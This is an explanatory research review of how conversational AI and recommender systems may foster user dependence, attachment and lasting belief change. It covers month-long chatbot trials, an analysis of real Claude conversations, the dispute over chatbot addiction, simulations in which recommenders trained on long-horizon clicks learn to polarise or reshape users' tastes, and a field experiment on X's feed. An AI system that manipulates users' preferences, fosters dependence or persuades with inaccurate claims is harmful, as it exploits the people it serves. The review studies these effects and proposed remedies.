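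In all these examples, the total grows even though no conversation has a larger effect than the first. Accumulation in the strict sense would require a itself to rise. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted generative AI more changed their beliefs more, so if a convincing conversation raised someone's trust, the next one might move them further. However, this finding compares different people and doesn't show that raising one person's trust would make that person easier to persuade.

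Experiments with repeated conversations could settle this. For *Talk2AI*, researchers randomly assigned people to one of four language models and had them discuss the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) over four weeks. They measured persuasion at every session, so the data can show whether the shifts shrink, hold steady or grow. Researchers would also need a group that stopped after the first week to separate the effect of a new conversation from what remains of the old ones. The month-long trial that Gausen described varied people's exposure, but it was about attachment to AI companions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

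### Lasting change without dependence

People can keep a belief without going back to whoever gave it to them. Participants in the conspiracy experiment had no further debunking sessions, yet they still held their new views two months later, which suggests that they didn't need the chatbot to maintain those views.

An effect that fades may create more dependence than one that lasts. If a chatbot's reassurance wears off overnight, an anxious user has a reason to come back in the morning. A follow-up survey that found no effect after a month would miss this dependence.

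People may also keep a way of thinking that they can use without the AI. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two later experiments by researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, with 1,514 American adults who held conspiracy beliefs about recent events. One followed the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and the other followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the debunking chatbot lowered participants' confidence in their theories by about seven points compared with chatting about cats and dogs. After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, the people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth about it would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive. If the first result holds up, participants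 applied what they had learned to a case the chatbot had never discussed with them, which is close to the opposite of dependence.

False beliefs can outlast the conversation too. In the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 per cent of the AI's checkable claims were mostly inaccurate, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A person can keep holding a false belief without the system, so withdrawing the system would reveal no dependence and leave the harm in place.

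The exception is a lasting belief about the system itself, which can keep someone relying on it. If an assistant convinces someone that doctors can't be trusted and that it gives better medical advice, that person may keep consulting it for years and lose touch with anyone who could replace it. Follow-up surveys about taxes or conspiracies can't detect this because they don't measure whom people turn to for advice.

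## Does repeated use make people dependent on AI systems?

Much of the evidence on whether people depend on AI systems comes from how often they use them, how attached they say they feel and what they write in their chats, rather than from taking the systems away. In one four-week experiment, people who talked to a friendlier chatbot became sadder about losing it and more interested in AI companionship than people who talked to a colder one. But the experiment did not test whether they had lost any skills or friendships.

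### Telling dependence from heavy use

Suppose a teacher plans all her lessons with a chatbot. A log of her sessions would show that she uses it often, but little about the role it plays in her life. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use conversational AI a similar amount can do so for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance, or as a central way of managing their emotions.

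A researcher could test whether a teacher relies on a chatbot by slipping a mistake she would normally catch into one of its lesson plans and seeing whether she teaches it. Attachment is a feeling, so the researcher would ask how she would feel if the chatbot disappeared, or see whether she gives up time to stay in touch with it. To test for a loss of skill, the researcher would have her plan a lesson alone and compare it with lessons she planned before she had the chatbot. To test for dependence, the researcher would take the chatbot away and see what she had lost.

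Questionnaires often mix up attachment, emotional dependence and functional dependence. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some measures of "AI dependence" adapt symptoms of behavioural addiction, such as craving and withdrawal, and may confuse emotional with functional dependence. Others measure strong attachment without any indicator of dependence. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes a definition of AI addiction that combines excessive attachment with difficulty in stopping. A teacher who couldn't finish her week's work without the chatbot might get the same score on such a scale as one who would miss its company, although the first would need time to relearn lesson planning and the second would need other company.

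The studies are also fairly weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 51 papers on trust, reliance, attachment and dependence in conversational AI. Of the 22 that reported original data, Yan rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan rated them alone, so another reviewer might have rated them differently.

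### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Experiments can show whether a chatbot makes people attached or attached people use it more, because the researchers decide who talks to which chatbot. Surveys can't easily separate the two. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trials behind Gausen's remarks on AI companionship. In one, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

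The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that outside researchers can modify. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers that makes the model seek a relationship with the user when added to those internal numbers and avoid one when subtracted. The trials used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, confided in users and signalled that it cared about them. At −1, it was cold and formal. Written instructions would have been less reliable, because a user can often undo them by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. In simulated tests, such requests barely changed the steered model.

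The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Most of the results below compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

After the first session, people rated the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbot fell by about 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold one rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold chatbot's rising ratings. People found the two about equally helpful throughout.

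Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of what the researchers call separation distress. On average, people with the warm chatbot scored 6 points higher. Scores rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster in the warmer settings. The difference in growth between the average warm and average cold setting works out at about 0.9 points a week, which only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

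Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. This might be an early sign of dependence, since distress at losing something helps make it hard to give up. But the statement also meant something different that week, because the conversations were ending for good, whereas on the first three Fridays they had only stopped until Monday. So the rise may partly reflect the ending itself, and not an attachment that had grown steadily over the month. Participants were also losing a pleasant paid routine, but that can't explain the gap between the warm and cold groups, because both received the same pay.

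Kirk and colleagues interpret the results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it or carry on with it). People with an addiction may want something more while liking it less. A gap between the two can also be healthy, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. In a good marriage, for example, the early excitement fades while the attachment deepens. But unlike most people in a deepening friendship, the study's participants also felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it as the weeks passed, especially in the warmer settings.

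They also looked at individual trends and found that separation distress rose while enjoyment fell for 23 per cent of participants, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of political topics with a cold one. These comparisons were randomised, so the chatbot and the topics probably caused the differences between groups. It is less certain that the pattern indicates dependency, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend. It could include someone whose enjoyment fell from 80 to 79 while their distress rose from 10 to 11.

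### What increased reliance, and what did not

The warm chatbot raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The researchers measured reliance by asking people whether they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. The topic made a larger difference, as people who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who debated politics. That gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

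Part of that gap is unsurprising, because a conversation about a difficult boss produces advice that someone can use the next day, while a debate about government policy usually doesn't. This might explain the gap in the first week, but it explains less well why the gap widened. Like Oberman's single number for reliance, neither question distinguishes people who follow advice blindly from people who check it first.

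Engagement, attachment and the wish for AI companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and people liked the warmest chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at a setting of 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

This makes it hard to infer a company's purpose from its chatbot's manner. A company that only wanted each conversation to be enjoyable would choose a moderately warm chatbot, and so would one that wanted users to become attached. Their choices would differ only if enjoyment and attachment peaked at different levels of warmth.

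Memory had little effect, although participants noticed it. Asked to rate from 0 to 100 whether their chatbot seemed to remember them, those whose chatbot had a memory gave it 84, and the others gave theirs 33. But memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or to most other measures. It raised ratings of how much the chatbot seemed like a friend by about 3 points, while warmth raised them by about 14. Warmth also made chatbots without a memory seem to have one. These results support the earlier doubt about the memory reset in Oberman's model, because deleting what a chatbot knows about someone would probably leave much of that person's attachment intact.

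A month with the warm chatbot brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health compared with the cold one. People felt slightly better straight after talking to it, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. They were not detectably worse off than people who had only a single session, but the political group was better off than the single-session group, so people who discussed emotional topics may have missed a small benefit they could have had from other conversations. The comparisons with the single-session group are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial.

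### Does using a companion create demand for one?

If using an AI companion makes people want more AI companionship, use could sustain itself. At the end of the month, people rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. The warm chatbot raised this rating by 5.8 points compared with the cold one, after adjusting for people's answers at the start. Emotional topics raised it by 7.5 points compared with political ones. Both comparisons were randomised, so they are good evidence that the experience changed what people intended to do.

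After a single session, neither warmth nor emotional topics had a detectable effect on this measure. Comparing the two trials can't establish that repeated use makes the difference, because participants answered the question at different times. People in the month-long trial answered on their last day with the chatbot, while people in the other trial answered about a month after their only session. A single session could have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it, and the effect of a month's use could fade just as quickly once the conversations stop. Following up with the month-long group a few months later would show whether that effect lasts.

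Other results in the paper are associations. People who felt sadder about separation were more likely to say they would seek companionship from AI in the future. The sadness may have increased their interest, but a lonely person might score highly on both measures for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

At the end of each trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so anyone who accepted gave up their own time. In the month-long trial 44 per cent accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice as high as after a single session. Again, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the trials. On average, acceptance did not differ detectably between warm and cold chatbots, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, so some of the goodbyes may have been politeness.

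These results don't show how much people would have used the chatbot by choice. Participants received £12 an hour and a bonus for completing each week. The payments kept attendance high, but they also meant the study couldn't observe one natural sign of dependence, which is that people keep coming back without being paid.

The trial may still show whether the chatbot's influence accumulated in the strict sense, because participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues plan to report those results separately.

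### Reliance in real conversations

Outside experiments, people decide how much to use a chatbot and what to tell it. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

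Three of the scales measured whether a conversation could distort what the user believed, what they valued or how they acted. The other four measured conditions that might make this more likely, including reliance and attachment. These are the rates for severe cases that Anthropic gives in its own summary:

| What the conversation showed | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Could distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
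| Could distort the user's value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Could distort the user's actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance, where the user seemed unable to function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection, where the user submitted to the AI's judgement | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment, where the user's identity seemed bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |

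All the severe forms except vulnerability occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Milder reliance was more common, with about one conversation in 150 showing early signs such as habitual checking or discomfort without the AI. The paper illustrates the scale with a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, where even severe reliance would appear in about 40,000 of them.

The rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a conversation severe when a person would rate it moderate. It also wrongly flagged some conversations for authority projection even though the user had made the AI play the servant.

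These are also rates per conversation, and the data don't link conversations by the same person. At one in 2,500, a million conversations would include 400 with severe reliance. Those could come from 400 people who had one such conversation each, or from ten people who had 40 each. The second possibility looks much more like dependence, but both would produce the same rate. Measuring whether someone's reliance grows would require following that person from one conversation to the next, which the study didn't do. It would also miss anyone who depended on Claude without mentioning it.

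The transcripts give some hints about what other support users had. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter came from people whose other support had collapsed, because friends, family or professionals were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the others had partial support. A transcript usually can't show whether someone stopped seeing friends because the chatbot was easier company, or turned to the chatbot because the friends had already gone.

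The study also found that, among conversations that users rated, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that individual users became more reliant, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as a change in who sent ratings or in how willing people were to discuss their problems.

### What approval ratings miss

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. But their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had already acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. For example, some people had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave high ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

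A rating can therefore reflect a harm only if the user notices and reports it. Someone who slowly stops making decisions alone may never feel the regret that would lead to a thumbs-down. Users who do regret following an AI's advice may never return to the conversation to rate it.

The researchers tested the preference model mentioned earlier on 360 artificial conversations, selected because they tended to provoke replies that took over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples of them. If it had given higher scores to replies that took over the user's judgement, their share of the chosen replies would have risen as the samples grew. Their share stayed about the same, so this preference model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

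That result is less worrying than the users' ratings, but it concerns only single replies. The preference model had no information about how a reply affected a user's later behaviour, so the test could not show whether training would favour a model that made users more reliant on it over many conversations.

### Taking the system away

Removing a system shows how much worse its users do without it, but it is easy to mistake the whole drop for lost skill. Suppose the teacher's lesson plans scored 60 out of 100 before she had a chatbot and 80 with its help from the first day. A year later, they still score 80 with the chatbot but only 50 without it, a drop of 30 points. She would have lost 20 of those points by giving up the chatbot on the second day, so only the other 10 reflect lost skill.

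She may also have missed a year's practice. If similar teachers without a chatbot improved from 60 to 70 that year, she is now 20 points behind them. A good experiment, whether on teachers, doctors who read scans with an AI system, or programmers who write code with one, would therefore test people without the AI at the start and end, and include a group that never had it. The researchers should also keep testing after they take the AI away. If the teacher is back to 60 after a week of planning her own lessons, she was not very dependent, but if it takes her a year, stopping would be a serious setback.

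Asking people whether they have lost a skill may not work as well. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) suggests that repeated use of AI can make people more confident without making their judgements more reliable, and that they are unlikely to notice. If this conjecture is right, the people who have lost the most skill may not be the ones who report it.

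Losing a skill is not necessarily harmful. *Who's in Charge?* does not count it as disempowering when someone loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation. A removal test would still show that the person depends on the satellites, but it would not show whether that dependence is objectionable.

Companies sometimes remove an AI system or part of one. When the companion app Replika stopped offering erotic roleplay, users wrote on Reddit about their grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but notes that they may not amount to a clinically diagnosable condition. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on companions that changed or disappeared, also finds that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

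The Replika case is good evidence that some users were attached to what they lost, but weaker evidence that they depended on it. Users who barely noticed the change had little reason to post about it, and people can grieve for something they can manage without. It would help to know how the same users were doing six months later and whether they had found company elsewhere.

### The dispute over chatbot addiction

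Researchers disagree about whether the worst cases amount to addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that they do. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use and compared them with six components of behavioural addiction set out by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

- salience, when the activity dominates someone's thoughts
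- mood modification, when they use it to change how they feel
- tolerance, when they need more of it for the same effect
- withdrawal, when they feel bad after cutting down
- conflict, when it interferes with the rest of their life
- relapse, when they try to cut down and fail

Cohen reports in *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* that salience and conflict were among the most common signs in the posts. One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again. Another described physical stress and chest pain when not chatting with AI, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Shen and colleagues found three types of problem use, in which people became absorbed in fictional roleplay, became attached to a companion, or got caught in an endless series of questions and answers. They argue that in all three types, users could get exactly what they wanted with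 almost no effort.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, had questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept, and they worry that researchers will treat an ordinary habit as a disease. According to Shen and colleagues, they objected that there was too little evidence of negative consequences or trouble functioning. Shen and colleagues are concerned that real problems will go undiagnosed.

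The Reddit posts partly answer the objection, because they describe damage to people's sleep, work, studies and relationships. But they can't show how common such cases are, and Shen and colleagues call them relatively rare. The researchers also found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence". They chose the forums and keywords by looking for posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so it is not very surprising that the posts matched the components of addiction. A stronger test would have clinicians assess a random sample of heavy users without knowing how much each person used chatbots.

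Even in a genuine case of dependence, the chatbot may not be the cause. In the posts, loneliness often lay behind attachment to companions, and many of the people absorbed in roleplay described excessive daydreaming. A chatbot might make these problems worse, or might just be where they show up. The trials by Kirk and colleagues give much better evidence about cause, because they randomised who got the warm chatbot. But they covered the general population for only a month, and a small average effect among 2,000 people could hide severe harm to a few.

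Shen and colleagues also point to features that discourage people from leaving. Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, warned users on its account deletion page that they would lose "the love that we shared". Such a message makes quitting emotionally harder just when someone has decided to do it. This is evidence of how the company designed its service, but it doesn't show that the language model behind the characters is disposed to keep users from leaving.

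What helped people stop using a chatbot depended on what it had given them. Deleting the app had mixed results. People absorbed in roleplay often did better when they took up writing, drawing or gaming, and people attached to a companion did better when they put time into friendships. These are users' own accounts, and those who found a substitute may have been less affected to begin with. If the accounts are right, the same chatbot could be easy to give up for someone with friends nearby but very hard for someone with nobody else to talk to.

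## Can a recommender system be rewarded for changing what its users want?

Influence can also last without dependence if it changes people's preferences. In simulations, a recommender system rewarded for clicks over a long period can get more reward by changing its users' tastes than by serving the tastes they arrived with. None of the simulations shows that a deployed recommender has learned to do this. In a recent field experiment, though, the feed on X (formerly Twitter) changed some users' political opinions.

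### How a change of taste can pay

Seeing a recommended article slightly changes a reader's interests, which then affect what she clicks on later. This change doesn't affect the score of a recommender trained only on the next click. But if the training counts clicks over months, an article that makes the reader easier to please later can earn a higher score than one she would prefer today.

Suppose a reader opens a news app on two days and sees one article each day. She clicks on 50 per cent of cooking articles and 30 per cent of angry political ones. Cooking articles leave her tastes alone, but one angry article today raises her chance of clicking on another tomorrow to 80 per cent. With a discount factor of γ, the two best plans earn

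cooking on both days: 0.5 + 0.5γ

politics on both days: 0.3 + 0.8γ

An app that counts only today's clicks (γ = 0) shows her the cooking article. Politics becomes the better plan once γ exceeds two thirds, and at γ = 0.9 it scores 1.02, against 0.95 for cooking. Judged by her original tastes, the politics plan serves her worse, because with those tastes she would have clicked an average of 0.6 times on the two political articles and once on the two cooking articles. The app's score leaves this out because it counts clicks from whatever tastes she has on the day.

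Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned more reward, so this can happen even if nobody at the company intends it and the app has no concept of persuasion. The plan resembles cultivation, except that the app gives up clicks today to change the reader's taste rather than to increase her reliance.

As with reliance, a short horizon doesn't prevent the change. If the reader had started with a 55 per cent chance of clicking on angry articles, the short-sighted app would still have shown her one, and her taste would have shifted in the same way.

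### Horizons that nobody chose

A designer who worried about this might set γ to zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether that is enough. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving users away raises the recommender's accuracy without changing anyone's preferences, so rising accuracy is poor evidence that preferences have shifted.

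Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve a program's performance but the program acts as if it wouldn't. They built a small game to find out when such incentives stop being hidden. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more in that round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A program with γ = 0 counts only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, and under ordinary training the programs almost always did.

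The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs then often cooperated, especially in large populations. Each copy still learned only from the present round, but the replacement step favoured copies that were doing well because they had cooperated earlier. Even without this step, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Its choices tended to repeat, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for having cooperated in the previous round.

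The effective time horizon of a program's training depends on both the discount factor written into the program and how its developers choose which versions to keep.

Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news service, where seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training produced recommenders that predicted clicks better and changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. But among recommenders that were less than 60 per cent accurate, population-based training caused less change, perhaps because a recommender must predict clicks fairly well before it can benefit from changing users' interests.

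They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each recommender to a different group of users so it can't benefit from the changes it made. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

### Polarising users in order to please them

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender that was supposed to look ahead, unlike those used by Krueger and colleagues. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. The "strong left" user initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. The other four users ranged from moderate left to strong right.

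These users' preferences could shift because of one rule, which made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side each time they saw one from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from field research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The rule makes an odd strategy worthwhile. Thirty left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks from the strong left user. Suppose instead that ten right-wing articles raised the user's interest in left-wing ones to 75 per cent, the highest level the simulation allowed. The recommender would get about one click from the first ten articles and 15 from the next 20, or 16 in all. (The figure of ten is only for illustration.)

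Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their politics, then showed them mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter and left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the rule didn't affect, got centrist articles. The strategy also appeared with partisan users who weren't part of its training.

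Nobody had rewarded the recommender for polarising users, though Sparr (2022) later did this deliberately in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. Polarising users also brought little extra reward. A crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations, and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because retraining kept producing the harmful strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The comparison is imperfect, since the crude recommender would show a partisan user three or four opposing articles by chance and so benefit from a little polarisation itself.

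Kasirzadeh and Evans also define tampering without mentioning intention. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In a simulation, researchers can switch that effect off and train a second recommender. They can't do that with real people, so they would have to estimate what the second recommender would have done.

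### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies forecast how a new recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose, so that it can estimate each person's current tastes and predict their next choice. The new recommender then offers the model a list of items, the model picks one and updates its estimate of the person's tastes, and the recommender offers another list.

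Forecasting a change in a user's tastes doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" they are willing to trust, rather than defining bad changes. In one, the person's tastes stay as they were at the start. In another, they change as they would under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. To measure how far a recommender departs from these shifts, the researchers ask how much someone with the tastes from a safe shift would have valued the items the user actually chose.

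They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. In some regions of taste, users also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. The table gives the average total engagement in each test, with penalised recommenders losing points for straying from the safe shifts:

| Recommender | By users' tastes at the time | By their starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
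|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but did so with items that users would have found worthless given their starting tastes. The short-horizon recommender also pushed users towards the same tastes, though less strongly.

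With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender did best on both safe measures, presumably because it could plan to avoid unwanted changes as well as to cause them. A long horizon is therefore a warning sign only when the reward ignores changes in people's preferences. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that relies on advertising might not accept it.

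Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But when the recommenders were trained entirely on choices simulated by the model, it estimated the unpenalised one's combined score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company that relied on the estimate and released any recommender scoring above 5 would have released this one.

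The safe shifts are also defined too narrowly. Someone who discovers jazz through a music service and loves it for life now has different tastes from the ones they started with and, probably, from the ones that random songs would have given them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they don't want a recommender that tries to keep people as they are.

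### Taking preferences out of the reward

Another approach is to let preferences change but keep the recommender from gaining reward when they do. It relies on causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's decision, through the things it affects, to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose choice of posts affects a user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The system may have an instrumental control incentive over the opinions, because they lie on a path from its decision to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for such an incentive. If the system could choose its effect on the user's opinions separately from all its other effects, would that choice affect its reward?

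A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. In the news app example, the path exists whenever γ is above zero, but changing the reader's taste earns more reward only when γ is above two thirds. The path is also weak evidence of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that a system can intentionally bring about an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome, but the path doesn't prove that the system intends it.

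In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the path from the reward calculation by scoring each action as if the user's preferences had developed under some default behaviour, such as random recommendations. If the default in the news app example leaves the reader's tastes unchanged, politics on both days now scores 0.3 + 0.3γ, which is less than cooking at every value of γ. Changing her taste no longer increases the app's reward. However, designers have to estimate how preferences would have developed by default, which they never observe.

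Kasirzadeh and Evans object to recommenders that rely on an outdated picture of the user, which counts against the simpler option of fixing preferences at their starting values. If someone takes up politics for reasons of their own, such a recommender might keep hiding political articles from them. Farquhar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting the system respond to changes it didn't set out to cause. In their toy example, an agent could push a bystander into a river to take a short cut and reach an ice cream before it melts. With their modification, the agent takes the long way round, but it uses the short cut if the bystander ends up in the river by accident.

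When Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in Krueger's simulated news service, it slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy. But interests still drifted, as they did somewhat even under completely random recommendations, because every article made users more interested in its topic. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate and showed people the same topics more often. So removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unplanned effects are harmless too, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

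They also left the recommender free to build loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service. Users' loyalty changed about as fast as before. A recommender trained this way would have no incentive to change what people want, but it could still have an incentive to make them come back more often.

### Users who were built to move

In all these simulations, the researchers themselves wrote the rule that lets recommendations change preferences. Krueger and colleagues point out that the shift happens in their news service "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they warn that real settings may differ. The results therefore show what training can do when users' preferences can be changed, but not how easily real people's preferences change.

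They also can't show whether a real recommender would learn the strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy with enough training. The versions companies use on large problems have no such guarantee. A real user's interests also change because of friends, elections and the weather, which would make it harder for training to pick out the small part the recommender caused.

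### What happened when X turned its algorithm on and off

Field experiments can show how much a feed influences real people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one from the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed posts from accounts they followed. The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They analysed the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

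Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. The experiment found no effect on party identification or on how much people disliked the other side. Most of the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely moved.

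Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. After seven weeks, people who had been using the algorithmic feed held much the same opinions whether they kept using it or switched it off. This part of the experiment included about 3,800 people, three times as many as the other part, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the lack of a comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the algorithm's influence lasts because it changes whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing those posts. If this is right, the influence lasts largely because people keep following the same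 accounts, and clearing the list of followed accounts might undo some of the change.

However, the researchers inferred persistence indirectly, by comparing two groups who had chosen their own feeds before the study began. To measure it directly, they would have had to switch the algorithm on for some people, switch it off again and question them later. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and keener on news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may differ in ways that no survey captured. For example, the algorithm may affect them more than it affected the people who were happy with it.

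During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on their political attitudes. Persistence would explain this result, because removing the algorithm would not undo changes it had already caused. Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people left Facebook did find some political effects, which fits this explanation, since leaving also removes the posts from followed accounts. But Facebook and X differ in many other ways, and X's algorithm may have been more partisan.

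### An effect of the feed or an incentive it learned

The X experiment shows that a feed can change people's opinions, but not that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because they made users easier to satisfy later. The posts it promoted were already popular, averaging about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 for posts in the chronological feed. An algorithm optimized only for immediate engagement could have produced the same result, and so could one that reflected its owner's preferences.

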